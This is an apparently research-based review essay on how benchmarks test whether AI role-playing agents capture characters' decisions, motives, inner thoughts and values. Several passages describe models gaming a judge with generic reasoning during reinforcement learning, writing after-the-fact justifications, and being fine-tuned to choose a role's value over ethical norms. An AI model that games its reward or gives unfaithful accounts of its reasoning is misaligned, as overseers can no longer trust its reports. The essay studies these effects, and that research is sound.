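highest expected accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

If readers agreed 95% of the time on half the questions and split evenly between two options on the other half, this limit would be 72.5%. A model that scored 70% would then be close to the best possible score, but if the limit were 92%, it could still improve a lot.

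The students' score of 92.01% is some evidence that the limit on LifeChoice scores is high, and if it held up with more readers, it would be the strongest reply to the objection. But each student apparently read only two of the six novels in full, so perhaps no two of them answered the same question after reading the full novel. The ten students who checked the dataset can't make up for this, because they had the experts' analyses and weren't predicting the characters' decisions.

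With enough readers, testers also wouldn't need a single correct answer. They could run the model many times and compare how often it picks each option with how often readers do, much as SimBench does with groups of people. If seven readers in ten expected Valjean to confess and three expected silence, a model that sometimes chose silence would lose few points. The split would show that the pages before the trial support more than one reading of him, which a fair test has to allow for. It wouldn't prove that Valjean could have gone either way, since each reader might be certain of his choice but interpret him differently.

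## Motives and inner thoughts

A model can correctly predict what a character does and still get the motive wrong, because most actions fit several motives. Pell might refuse to forgive Mrs Dunn's debt because he dreads the workhouse, because he wants to teach her thrift, or because he once quarrelled with her husband. A model that had him refuse for any of these reasons would pass a test that checks only decisions.

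Bayes' rule shows how little the refusal reveals:

odds of fear over thrift afterwards = odds beforehand × P(action | fear) / P(action | thrift)

A frightened Pell might refuse 95% of the time, and a Pell who wanted to teach Mrs Dunn a lesson 90%. The ratio is about 1.06, so his refusal barely changes the odds between the two motives. If her brother offers to pay the debt, the frightened Pell might take the money 95% of the time, and the Pell who wanted to teach her a lesson only 10%. The ratio is then 9.5, so taking the money is strong evidence that he was frightened.

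Novels may not contain such a scene for every motive a reader might suspect, so most researchers have instead examined what models write about motives.

A character's motive is also different from whatever caused the model to write a line. Pell's dread of losing the shop exists only in the story. At best, a test can show that the motive in the profile controls what the model has Pell do.

### Picking a motive from a list

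The simplest task is to recognise a motive. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling*, wrote 445 four-option questions about the main characters of novels published in 2022 and 2023. One is about Nora Stephens, an ambitious literary agent who decides not to continue a summer relationship at a distance. The options are that she:

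- fears long-distance relationships are doomed
- needs to focus on her growth and independence
- feels that her goals and her partner's no longer match
- worries that their arguments are harming her

Any of these motives could lead to the same decision, so knowing the decision isn't enough to identify the motive. GPT-4 Turbo chose the first, citing Nora's history of being dumped and her protectiveness.

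GPT-4 wrote the questions from chapter summaries on SuperSummary, which was also the source for LifeChoice. Some could be answered using only common sense or grammar, so the researchers had GPT-4 replace the wrong options with more plausible motives worded like the correct one. Two annotators then removed about 30% of the questions.

The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy with different profiles. Guessing would get 25%.

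| What GPT-4 Turbo received | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Profile from the experts' material | 63.07% |
| Profile that a model wrote from the novel | 57.75% |
| The model's profile without personality | 57.08% |
| The model's profile without events | 48.54% |
| Only the personality part of the model's profile | 42.62% |
| No profile | 40.90% |

GPT-4 Turbo did much better than chance even without a profile. Either some of the questions were still guessable or the model already knew something about the books, which Yuan and colleagues accept is possible. With the experts' profile, the model scored about 38 points above chance, but the profile added only about 22 of those points.

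Events mattered far more than personality. The researchers attribute this to events providing background to a decision and revealing other sides of a character. But the profiles cover the whole novel, and the rule against giving away the motive applied only to the scenario and the question, so a profile's description of events may simply state the motive.

Two people who used the experts' profiles averaged 72.58%. They may have missed the rest because the profiles left out something important, or because the official answers were debatable. The annotators checked four things about each question: that the decision was meaningful, that it was made by the right character, that the question concerned the motive, and that it didn't leak the answer. They were not asked to check whether the official motive was correct. A model that scored far above 73% might understand the characters better than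 people do, or it might just interpret summaries the way GPT-4 does.

Within these limits, the task shows that a model can connect a character's history to a plausible motive, but not that the model would act on that motive when playing the character.

### Explaining the action afterwards

PersonaGym, which has 10,000 questions for 200 personas, comes closer to role-play because the agent has to explain its own actions. According to *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), the benchmark's Action Justification score measures whether these explanations are coherent and suit the persona. *MOA* (2025) describes a separate task, Expected Action, in which the agent chooses what to do in a scenario. This task makes it harder to defend Lai and colleagues' table, which leaves the box for decisions empty for PersonaGym.

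*Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 scored highest of ten models, with 4.51 out of 5. That score combines all the PersonaGym tasks, including speaking style and the avoidance of toxic replies, so it is not a score for motivation.

A justification can be misleading because the model may compose it after the fact. A language model writes a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text so far. When a tester asks Pell why he refused, that text already contains his profile and his refusal, so the model can write a reason that fits both without drawing on whatever produced the refusal.

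A tester could check for this by planting an action in the transcript, such as Pell forgiving the debt, and then asking him why he did it. A capable model would probably find a reason that fits the character, perhaps that widows talk and a shopkeeper depends on his good name, even though the model never chose to forgive the debt. If justifications for planted actions scored as high as those for the model's own actions, the scores would mostly measure skill at inventing justifications.

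Asking the model for its reason before its choice is better, because the choice can then depend on the reason. But the model may still write a reason that fits the choice it would have made anyway.

Characters also give false reasons, so a judge who compared Pell's words with his profile could mark a faithful cover story as wrong. Pell's statements about his motives are evidence of how he talks about himself, which is closer to surface fidelity than to deep fidelity. *Beyond Recall* makes a similar point about PersonaGym as a whole, which is that a system can keep up a persona's voice without ever accurately predicting that person's decisions.

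### Reconstructing a thought

Inner thoughts avoid the problem of lying, since a character can deceive only himself in them. Novels sometimes provide these thoughts, which can serve as reference answers. *Guess What I am Thinking* uses George R. R. Martin's fantasy series *A Song of Ice and Fire*, which tells each chapter from one character's point of view. Its benchmark, ROLETHINK, has two sets of thoughts.

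For the first, GPT-4o searched the chapters for passages describing a character's thoughts, and people filtered the results. The researchers then hid each thought and had models write it from the character's profile and the preceding text. In one item, Ned Stark is talking to Queen Cersei about the danger to her children. The hidden thought is about what his wife would do if Jon, the boy he has raised as his illegitimate son, threatened her own children.

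The second set covers moments when the novels don't state the character's thoughts. GPT-4o extracted motives from character analyses on fan websites, and the reference answers are monologues based on this material. In one, Tyrion Lannister confronts his father with a crossbow. He recalls the wrongs his father has done him and decides that he can only be free by escaping his father's shadow.

#### How MIRROR works

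The researchers also propose a method for writing such thoughts, called MIRROR, which has three steps:

1. **Recall.** The model lists past events that the scene might bring to mind, 2.6 on average. A program then searches the character's earlier chapters for passages related to each event.
2. **Other people's reactions.** The model works out who or what might respond to the character's possible actions, and how. When Jon Snow considers deserting the Night's Watch to join his brother Robb's rebellion, Robb might welcome him, his commander would be disappointed, and the Watch would hunt him down.
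3. **Reflection and summary.** The model discards whatever is irrelevant and turns the rest into a thought in the character's voice.

The first step, recall, keeps the search from depending on the wording of the scene. CHARMAP, the search method tested on LifeChoice, does this too, but it starts from the character's description instead of recalled events. In the researchers' tests, removing recall lowered the score for Martin's thoughts the most, from 3.2 to 2.4 out of 5. The score was 2.7 without the second step and 3.0 without the third.

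#### Why one set scores higher

| | Martin's own thoughts | Thoughts based on analyses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of items | 405 | 211 |
| Average length of reference answer | 90 tokens | 301 tokens |
| Best score from GPT-4o as judge | 3.1 out of 5 | 4.6 out of 5 |
| Best score from human annotators | 3.2 out of 5 | 4.4 out of 5 |
| What the judge's prompt includes | Reference answer, model's thought | Profile, scene, model's thought |

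The researchers say the gap exists because reproducing a specific thought is harder than writing a plausible one. That is probably true, but another possible reason is that GPT-4o helped prepare the second set, whose references may therefore contain the sort of orderly reasoning that language models produce anyway. Tyrion's monologue reads more like an essay on why he kills his father than like the thoughts of a man holding a crossbow. It also calls his father's insult to Tysha, his first wife, the final straw. In the novel, Tyrion shoots only after his father insults her again in the conversation that follows, so the reference seems to have been written to explain an outcome that was already known.

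It is unclear whether the judge used these references. The paper describes the judge as comparing each thought with a reference, but the prompt it prints for the second set doesn't include one. If the judge used that prompt, the scores for the two sets are not on the same scale, because a 4.6 on the second set means that GPT-4o found the thought plausible, while a 3.1 on the first means that the thought contained most of what Martin wrote.

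GPT-4o may have influenced the scores more as a judge than as a writer. With MIRROR on the second set, it gave its own thoughts 4.5 and Claude 3.5's 4.0, while human annotators gave GPT-4o's 4.2 and Claude's 4.4. But the annotators also scored the second set much higher than the first, so GPT-4o's judging can't explain the whole gap between the sets.

The rubric for the first set is also very strict, since a thought must contain every element of the reference to score 4 or more. If a model had Ned think that he can't let Cersei's children die for their mother's crimes, the thought would capture why he warns her to flee, but it would lose points for leaving out Jon and his wife. The first set therefore tests whether a model can recover a particular thought, even though a character can have many thoughts that fit the same motive.

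Some of the reference answers are also questionable. One of the paper's two examples from the first set is a thought attributed to Stannis Baratheon. He isn't on the paper's list of 22 characters, and Martin never writes from his point of view. The passage seems to be adapted from something Stannis says aloud to his adviser Davos.

#### Whether the figures can be trusted

A third measure might have settled the matter, because it allows the two sets to be compared on one scale. A separate model estimated how likely each generated thought was to imply the reference. The second set scored higher here too, but the gap is strangely regular. It is exactly 6.3 points in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and method, although the two sets contain different scenes.

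The same pattern appears in tests of whether writing a thought first improves other kinds of role-play. With MIRROR, four of five models gained exactly 6.30 points on each of two tasks, LifeChoice and Yuan and colleagues' motivation task. Gains from separate runs on hundreds of questions would normally differ by a point or more, so these experiments should be repeated before anyone relies on the figures. Thinking in character may still lead to better choices.

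The books' popularity is a further complication because models may have been trained on both the novels and much discussion of them. The models evidently hadn't memorized the hidden thoughts word for word, since they scored between 2.0 and 2.6 on Martin's thoughts when given only a short introduction to the character and the scene. But fans have written far more about why Tyrion kills his father than about what Ned thinks in a single paragraph, which could also make the second set easier.

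Three literature experts read 100 generated thoughts from each method, and their comments may be the most informative result. They found that the thoughts kept the characters' voice and vocabulary, and were more logically connected than the references but less emotionally complex. Models conveyed open anger or fear better than conflicted loyalty or suppressed guilt. A model may therefore write a thought that sounds like Pell and gives a clear reason for refusing Mrs Dunn, but leave out the shame that makes refusing hard for him.

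### Tracing conduct to a motive

A judge model can also look for motives in open role-play, where no reference thought exists. In *EvolvingWorld*, the judge checks whether a character's decisions can be traced to a core motivation. This check catches random behaviour, but a capable model can pass it easily because almost any action can be traced to almost any motive. For example, if Pell forgives the debt, the judge could attribute this to fear that a reputation for cruelty will ruin his shop and send him to the workhouse. To decide whether fear explains his choice, the judge would have to consider whether a frightened Pell would have been more likely to do something else.

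The best models seem to have little left to gain on this criterion. Claude Opus 4.6 averages 99.00 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages 98.49, though Sonnet is also the main judge. Opus scores 95.36 for the motivations it writes before each scene. The judge rates these on whether they fit the profile and the situation and are specific enough to guide behaviour.

The scores for motivation and values in *AdaMARP* are also close together. The team's fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.08 out of 10, and GPT-5-Chat scored 9.03. The small model may have learned to stick to a stated motive, but it probably doesn't understand motives as well as GPT-5-Chat does.

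#### Scoring the thinking itself

*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* goes further by having a judge score the reasoning that a model writes before it replies. The model first works out what the other person wants. It then considers how the character would feel, given the character's past, and how much of that feeling they would show, hide or use against the other person. Finally, it picks the short-term goal and approach that the character would choose, even if that choice is impulsive or unwise.

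During training, the model receives a reward with three parts:

reward = α × format + β × thinking + γ × answer

The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The thinking score covers the three steps and whether the reply is consistent with them. The consistency check would penalise a Pell who reasons his way to a refusal and then forgives the debt. But a model can also pass it by writing a thought that only announces the reply. For example, "I must refuse her, for I cannot spare the money" is consistent with a refusal but would suit any creditor.

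During training, the researchers' models kept producing stock thoughts, actions and lines that could belong to many characters, even as their rewards rose. The judge scored such phrases highly although they had little to do with the character's beliefs or motives.

To counter this, the team measured how much the profile affected each word. They compared the model's uncertainty about the next word with and without the profile:

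s = H(without profile) − H(with profile)

H is entropy, which is high when many words are about equally likely and low when one word is nearly certain. Suppose that without the profile, Pell is equally likely to say "forgive" or "refuse", so the entropy is 1 bit. With the profile, he says "refuse" with 90% probability, and the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. The difference is 0.53 bits, and if that exceeded a set threshold, the method would treat the word as specific to Pell. Training then gives such words more weight in successful replies and penalizes them less in unsuccessful ones.

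This is a good idea, because it checks whether the profile makes a difference instead of relying on how the reasoning reads. But the measure misses changes that leave the entropy the same. If the model gives "forgive" a 90% probability without the profile and "refuse" a 90% probability with it, the entropy is 0.47 in both cases, so s is 0. The profile has reversed Pell's decision, yet the method would treat the word as unrelated to him. Comparing the probabilities of the words themselves would detect this change.

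The results also suggest that reasoning a judge rates highly doesn't reliably make a portrayal more faithful. The table shows the character fidelity scores from CoSER's scene test. Both trained versions used the three-step reasoning, and the version in the last column also used the word weighting.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With word weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
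| Qwen3-4B | 35.72 | 34.64 | 39.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.42 | 34.45 | 37.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.22 | 35.08 | 33.99 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered fidelity in both Qwen models, and the weighting restored or improved it. Llama did best without the weighting. For Qwen2.5-7B, the full method raised the average over CoSER's four areas from 41.31 to 47.74, but character fidelity hardly changed. The gains were in the scores for the story and for how human the characters seemed. A developer who looked only at the average might conclude that the model had learned to reason like its characters.

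### A motive the character never speaks

All of these tests depend on a motive appearing somewhere in the text, but some characters are most believable when their motives stay unstated. *Deep Persona* (Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) describes role-playing agents designed for uses such as training clinicians to assess suicide risk. A real patient may not know why he pushes people away, so a trainee learns little from a simulated patient who explains it.

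Their profiles have three layers. The outer layer sets the tone and style of the replies. The middle layer contains beliefs and facts that the character reveals only under certain conditions, such as after the trainee has earned the patient's trust. The inner layer contains motives that must influence every reply but never be mentioned by the character. For example, the prompt may tell the agent that the character seeks approval but must never say so.

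An expert supplies this material in an interview about the character's history, fears, needs and habits of avoidance. The agent may also describe gestures, which can reveal a hidden motive too. In one scenario, a patient called Danny arrives late, wearing sunglasses indoors, and stands by the door with his fists clenched, so the trainee can see that something is wrong before he explains anything.

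Most of the tests above would give misleading results for such an agent. If a tester asked it to justify an action, it would have to give a reason other than its real motive, and a judge looking for that motive in its words should not find it. The motive could only show in a pattern of behaviour. For example, a character who craves approval might agree too quickly, apologise for small things and change his story when the listener frowns.

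Dror and colleagues measured how natural the dialogue seemed but did not test for such patterns. They scored qualities such as emotional fit and shared attention, using measures adapted from a clinical tool for assessing autism, and calculated how far the scores were from those of conversations between people. Two of their characters came closer to human conversation than earlier dialogues between people and language models had. This is a good result for a training tool, but a character could talk naturally while ignoring the motive in its inner layer.

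A better test would be to give the same patient one of four hidden motives and have readers guess which one from the transcript. If they were right about a quarter of the time, the rate expected by chance, the motive would have had no visible effect. If they were right much more often and the patient never mentioned the motive, it must have shaped how he behaved.

### Changing only the motive

The most direct evidence would come from changing a character's motive, keeping the rest of the profile the same and seeing whether the agent's choices change. Suppose one version of Pell fears the workhouse and the other wants to teach Mrs Dunn to manage her money. A tester could run each version 20 times in two scenes:

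| Scene | Fearful Pell | Pell the teacher | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mrs Dunn asks him to forgive the debt, and he refuses | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 5 points |
| Her brother offers to pay, and he takes the money | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 70 points |

These invented results would be strong evidence that the motive controls the choice. The first scene matters as much as the second because it shows that the new motive hasn't made Pell behave differently everywhere. If the agent took the brother's money equally often in both versions, the motive in its profile would have no effect on that choice, however well Pell explained himself.

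Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the character's profile, though their model answered questions about the character rather than playing it. ANIMASK removed most of the profile at decision points during role-play, and the word weighting described above compares a model's output with and without the profile. Removing a profile can show that it matters, but not that a particular motive leads to the right choice. To show that, the tester has to replace one motive with another.

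It is better to replace the motive by changing Pell's past than by stating what he now wants, so that the model has to work out the motive itself. In one version, Pell's father died in the workhouse. In the other, his brother drank himself to death, having never learned to manage because the family kept paying his debts. If the profile instead said that Pell would rather lose money than let relatives rescue a debtor, the model would only have to follow an instruction, much as LifeChoice's motive text revealed some of its answers.

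This changes an event as well as a motive, which is hard to avoid because events give rise to motives. The rest of the profile also has to suit both versions. Pell's habit of counting the till twice can stay, since a frightened man and a strict believer in thrift might both do it. A line about how badly he sleeps after a slow week would have to go, because it suggests fear.

Finally, the tester should find out what readers expect the character to do before running the model. If readers of the second history think Pell would still take the brother's money half the time, an agent that always turned it down would be overplaying its new motive. People usually act for more than one reason, and Pell has to keep the shop running as well as wanting to teach Mrs Dunn a lesson.

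## Values that conflict with the model's training

Unlike a motive, which explains one act, a value should show up in many. If Pell refuses Mrs Dunn because he ranks security above kindness, the same ranking should affect how he treats a beggar or a sick employee. Values are awkward to test in a language model because the model has leanings of its own. Huang, Durmus and colleagues studied hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models and found that the models typically supported prosocial values and resisted others, such as moral nihilism.

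When a character's values differ from the model's, a low score is ambiguous. The model may be unable to play the character, or its training may have made it more likely to make other choices. The test may also be wrong about the character.

### Rating values and ranking them

Most value tests borrow from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as power and benevolence, tend to conflict. Psychologists measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes a series of people. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them on a six-point scale.

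*RVBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) rated agents with a revised version of this questionnaire and compared the ratings with a reference set for 25 characters. Its dilemmas instead test how agents rank values.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose Pell should score 6 on security and 2 on benevolence. An agent that scores 6 and 5 ranks the two values correctly, but it is playing a man who is nearly as kind as he is careful. Ratings can also miss a conflict. Security and benevolence aren't opposites in Schwartz's theory, and someone can easily score high on both. Only a situation like Mrs Dunn's debt makes Pell choose between them.

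GLM-4 came closest to the characters' values, but Wang and colleagues found that agents fell short in consistency, stability and flexibility. The test used only 25 characters, so a small lead for one model might not hold with a different set.

### Whether values survive a change of subject

An agent playing Pell might express the right values at first but different ones after a chat about chess. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, tested 21 models for this kind of change. One copy of a model played a character such as Gandalf, and another played a user who raised an unrelated topic, such as a joke or a poem. After three messages, the researchers gave the first copy an item from the values questionnaire. They repeated this for every item, character and topic.

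They then ranked the characters on each value and checked whether the ranking stayed the same after conversations on different topics. Suppose a model plays a vicar, a ship's surgeon and Pell. After a chat about chess, the vicar ranks first on benevolence, the surgeon second and Pell third. If the surgeon and Pell swap places after a chat about poetry, the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.5. It would be 1 if the order had stayed the same.

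The best model in 2024, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, averaged 0.43 for 60 characters from Tolkien and 0.50 for 50 real people. Longer conversations made the order less stable.

The Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, from the same researchers, uses 50 new characters and longer, more varied conversations. Qwen2.5-VL-72B leads with 0.813, and Llama-3.3-70B scores 0.810. Mixtral scores only 0.281, so the test hasn't become easier, and the high scores probably reflect better models. The leaderboard doesn't include the newest models.

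The stability score doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that always played Pell as kinder than the vicar would get a perfect score even if that were wrong. Flowers Team researchers also check whether the answers fit Schwartz's theory, for example whether answers to questions about the same value correlate. Psychologists accept a score above 0.90 on one standard measure, the comparative fit index. The best model gets 0.845 and most get less than 0.75, so the questionnaire may not measure quite the same thing in simulated characters as in people.

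### Heroes, egoists and villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, built the Moral RolePlay benchmark to test whether models play bad characters worse than good ones. They took scenes from CoSER's collection of novels and had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each character to one of four moral levels. The test set has 800 characters, 200 from each level. The prompt describes the model as an expert actor and includes the character's profile and the scene.

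The table shows the average fidelity score at each level, along with how common such characters were in the full dataset of 54,591 portrayals.

| Level | Characters | Share of full dataset | Average fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.6% | 2.62 |

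As in CoSER's scene test, a judge model rates the severity of each flaw from 1 to 5. The score is then:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

D is the sum of the deductions, Dₘ is the largest single deduction and T is the number of turns the character speaks. Suppose an agent playing Pell speaks for four turns, and the judge finds two flaws, with severities of 3 and 2. Then D is 5, Dₘ is 3 and T is 4, so the score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

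In the formula, each extra point of severity lowers the score by 0.5 or 0.6, so the 0.59 gap between paragons and villains amounts to about one more point of severity per character. Models play villains worse on average, but they don't fail completely, even though the paper's subtitle ("On the Failure of LLMs to Role-Play Villains") might suggest they do.

The bonus for turns could also distort the comparison. It compensates characters who speak more for having more chances to make mistakes, but three extra turns add 0.45 points, slightly more than the 0.43 drop from flawed-but-good characters to egoists. If egoists speak less in their scenes, part of the drop comes from the bonus.

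#### Why the drop comes at egoism

The drop from Level 2 to Level 3 is by far the largest, while the drop from egoists to villains is only 0.09. Pell probably belongs with the egoists because he puts his own security first, though he isn't a schemer.

The drop in scores at the egoists fits better with a general habit of being helpful, which interferes as soon as a character looks after himself, than with avoidance of harmful content. If models were mainly avoiding harmful content, the largest drop should come at the villains, who set out to hurt people. Rarity doesn't explain the drop either. Villains are scarce in the novels, but egoists are slightly more common than paragons and still score half a point lower.

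Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, partly because models did worst on traits that conflict with it. The average penalty was 3.41 for negative traits such as cruelty, compared with 3.16 for positive ones. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), a longer preprint by Yi, Jiang and colleagues, gives penalties for individual traits, and some of them don't fit this explanation. Among villains, the penalty was 3.33 for cruelty but 3.74 for loyalty, which no developer trains a model to avoid. Even among moral paragons, loyalty had a penalty of 3.43. Only 23 of the villains were loyal, and their other traits may have caused the penalty, but the same caution applies to the traits that support the safety-training explanation.

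The paper also argues that playing villains lowers scores most for models with strong safety training, and its main example is Anthropic's Claude models. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 lost 0.75 points between Level 1 and Level 4, but Grok-4-fast lost 0.72, Qwen3-Max lost 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.64. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored lowest as villains. Nobody measured how much safety training each model had, so the argument relies on the developers' reputations.

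#### Shouting instead of scheming

In the most revealing example, Maeve, a fairy queen, tries to charm and trick her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 had Maeve drop the charm and insult Erawan, who replied with threats. GLM-4.6, which scored highest on villains, had the two probe each other with smiles and veiled provocations.

Under the formula, deductions of 5 and 3 leave Claude's Maeve with 0.5 points before the bonus for turns, while a single deduction of 4 leaves GLM's Maeve with 2.6.

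Claude's version made Maeve thoroughly unpleasant but not deceitful. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression. That is plausible, but a convincing trick is also harder to write than an insult, because the writer has to keep track of what Maeve knows, what Erawan believes and what she wants him to believe. Asking the models to reason first didn't help. Their average score for villains was 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without.

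### Choosing between the role and the rules

Moral RolePlay mainly scores the portrayal, whereas RoleCDE tests the character's choice. Lai and colleagues wrote 7,957 scenarios, one for each role, and turned each into an easy, a medium and a hard dilemma. This makes 23,871 dilemmas. (The Lai and colleagues abstract in the conference proceedings says "nearly 240k", which must be a slip.)

The prompt describes the role and the scenario, then lists three "alignment values", which are the ethical norms for that situation. It continues "But your value is" and states one value that opposes them. Option A always follows the norms and option B always follows the role's value. The model picks one and gives a reason, and a judge model sorts the answer into one of four types:

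| Decision type | Option | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-following (RF) | B | One-sided |
| Role-compromise (RC) | B | Weighs both sides |
| Alignment-compromise (AC) | A | Weighs both sides |
| Alignment-following (AF) | A | One-sided |

The main score is the Decision Bias Ratio, which is the share of decisions that favour the role:

DBR = (RF + RC) / (RF + RC + AC + AF)

GPT-4.1 chose the role's value most often of the 17 models, with a ratio of 0.5851 (RF 0.2901 plus RC 0.2950). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest ratio, 0.1263, choosing the ethical norm in about seven cases out of eight. Twelve of the models chose the role's value less than half the time, a pattern Lai and colleagues call "Role-Value Decoupling". Making the dilemmas harder had little effect on the results.

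The four shares in the row for GPT-5.1 add up to 0.8459 instead of 1, so the row either has an error or omits about 15% of the model's decisions. Its published ratio is 0.2463, but dividing by the actual total, as the formula requires, gives 0.2912. The shares for GLM-4-32B add up to 0.9411. The missing answers may be refusals, or replies that the judge couldn't classify. Knowing which would be useful, because refusing to play a corrupt official is different from playing him as honest.

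The method also doesn't fully support the division into four types. To decide whether a reason weighs both sides, the judge looks for explicit signs of a trade-off, such as "although" or "however", so a model could move from role-following to role-compromise just by adding a polite clause. The ratio avoids this problem because it depends only on which option the model picked. But since the role's option is always B, a model that tends to pick the first option would look ethical. Swapping the options in half of the dilemmas would be an easy way to control for this bias.

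Two models appear both here and on the Stick to Your Role leaderboard. Llama-3.1-70B has a stability of 0.763 and a Decision Bias Ratio of 0.348. GLM-4-32B is less stable, at 0.523, but has a higher ratio, at 0.467. These results show that a model can keep its characters' values in a steady order without acting on the value that a prompt assigns, though two models are too few to establish a pattern.

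### Training a model to choose the role

Lai and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on examples derived from RoleCDE. They used supervised fine-tuning on answers that chose the role's value, and direct preference optimisation to train the models to prefer such answers to ones that followed the norms. The table shows the range of Decision Bias Ratios across eight categories of role, such as business and family.

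| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% to 15% | 80% to 89% | 71% to 82% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9% to 24% | 55% to 71% | 52% to 74% |

These changes are large for one pass through the training data. Telling the original models to think step by step had almost no effect by comparison.

It is less clear whether the models learned anything about character. Every answer that the training encouraged chose option B, so a model could do well by learning to pick B. It could also learn to repeat the stated value, and the BLEU score for overlap between Qwen's reasons and the value statements did rise from 1.7 to 5.0 after supervised fine-tuning. Ruling out both shortcuts would require shuffling the options and using profiles that imply the value without stating it.

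Training a model to set ethical norms aside could also affect how it behaves outside the role. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Qwen's score fell from 65.6% to 62.6% after supervised fine-tuning and to 62.4% after preference optimisation. Llama's score changed by less than a point. Lai and colleagues reasonably describe the overall effect on general ability as small, but Qwen's 3-point fall on TruthfulQA deserves a follow-up because its scores on the other three general tests changed by 1 point or less.

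### A compliance officer who obeys the law

The larger problem with RoleCDE is its reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the ethical norms for each scenario, then wrote a value for the role that directly opposed them, so every scenario has a conflict whether or not it suits the character.

The trade compliance officer has to decide whether to report a minor violation when doing so would delay an urgent shipment. Reporting violations is her job. If the test assigns her a value such as keeping goods moving at any cost, it counts an agent that has her report the violation as favouring alignment over the role. But most readers of her original one-sentence description, which says that she provides information on export regulations, would call that agent faithful.

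One of the paper's examples has the same fault. The role is a community leader who connects her neighbours and often reports local problems, but her assigned value is to "champion individual autonomy and personal gain over communal considerations". An influential resident threatens to withdraw support from community projects unless she puts his demands first. The original Qwen model had her stand by the community, which counted against it. The fine-tuned model had her give in and explain that her role was to champion personal gain. That answer counted as role-consistent, though it seems out of character for the community leader described.

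Human reviewers should have caught this. Four annotators reviewed every scenario under instructions to reject dilemmas that contradicted the role's profile. In 2,528 cases, almost a third, at least one annotator doubted the strength of the conflict, and a single group leader then decided the case. The finished dataset has 23,871 dilemmas, exactly three for each of the 7,957 scenarios that went into the check, so the group leader apparently repaired or accepted every doubtful case.

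RoleCDE states the assigned value in the prompt, so the value is part of the character the model has to play. A corrupt compliance officer, for example, is a realistic character. A model that ignores the line "But your value is" has ignored an instruction, and the Decision Bias Ratio measures how often models follow that instruction. It is a weaker measure of fidelity to a character, because the rest of the profile often conflicts with the assigned value and a good actor would have to reconcile the two.

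Pell is an example of a better test item. His profile says he values security because his father died in the workhouse, and his habits fit that value. If an agent has him forgive the debt, it is much harder to argue that the test was wrong about his values.

### Unable, unwilling or right

A low score on any of these tests can therefore have three causes, and each predicts something different:

| Cause | What would reveal it |
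| --- | --- |
| The model can't work out what the character would do | It also gets the choice wrong when asked to predict it from outside the role |
| The model knows, but its training favours another choice | It predicts the choice correctly but doesn't make it in the role |
| The reference answer is wrong | Readers who see only the profile agree with the model |

CHARM used a similar pair of runs to separate knowing a character's limits from keeping to them. Moral RolePlay has no such comparison. Yi and colleagues varied the wording between "You are the character" and "You are playing the role", which made almost no difference, but the model was playing the character in both cases.

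In terms of the two weights in Zhang and colleagues' ANIMASK, an unable model misjudges how strongly the profile implies an action, while an unwilling model judges this correctly but tends not to produce the action for any character. These failures need different remedies. More examples of misers might help a model that misinterprets Pell, but wouldn't help one that interprets him correctly and softens him anyway.

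RoleCDE offers some indirect evidence of a trained preference. The ratio falls from 0.59 for GPT-4.1 to 0.29 for the newer GPT-5.1, even after the correction, and from 0.51 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.23 for its successor, V3.2. Both developers' newer models are unlikely to have become worse at understanding a one-line value, so their training probably made them more inclined to follow ethical norms. The newer models may also be better at noticing when the assigned value doesn't suit the role, in which case some of the fall is an improvement.

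The large effect of fine-tuning also suggests that the small models could already pick the role's option but tended not to. Picking a letter is easy, though, so this doesn't show that a model could write a cunning Maeve if that tendency were removed.

#### Evidence that models can adopt other values

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) give the best evidence against the idea that models cannot adopt values other than their own. They told seven models to imagine being someone who greatly valued one thing, such as power or benevolence, and included a short description from Schwartz's work. The models then answered questionnaires about their values, personality, everyday behaviour and giving to charity. The full study covers more than 5 million questions.

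The researchers combined the answers into simulated populations and compared these with human studies. They first mapped the ten values for each population, placing related values close together, and measured how well the model's map could be laid over the human one. With the best mix of answers, the models scored between 77 and 88, where 100 is a perfect match. That mix included answers from a model with no assigned value, to represent the roughly half of people who have no single dominant value.

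This part of the evidence is a little circular, because a model that has just been told it values status and control will naturally agree with a questionnaire item about them.

The results for behaviour are more impressive because those questions are less similar to the wording of the prompt. Yehudai and colleagues calculated how strongly each value was associated with each behaviour in the simulated population, then correlated these associations with those found in humans. The average correlation was 0.78 for a game about giving money to charity and about 0.72 for everyday behaviour, but only 0.39 for a scale of helpfulness towards others. For Llama-3-8B, the correlation on that scale was slightly below zero.

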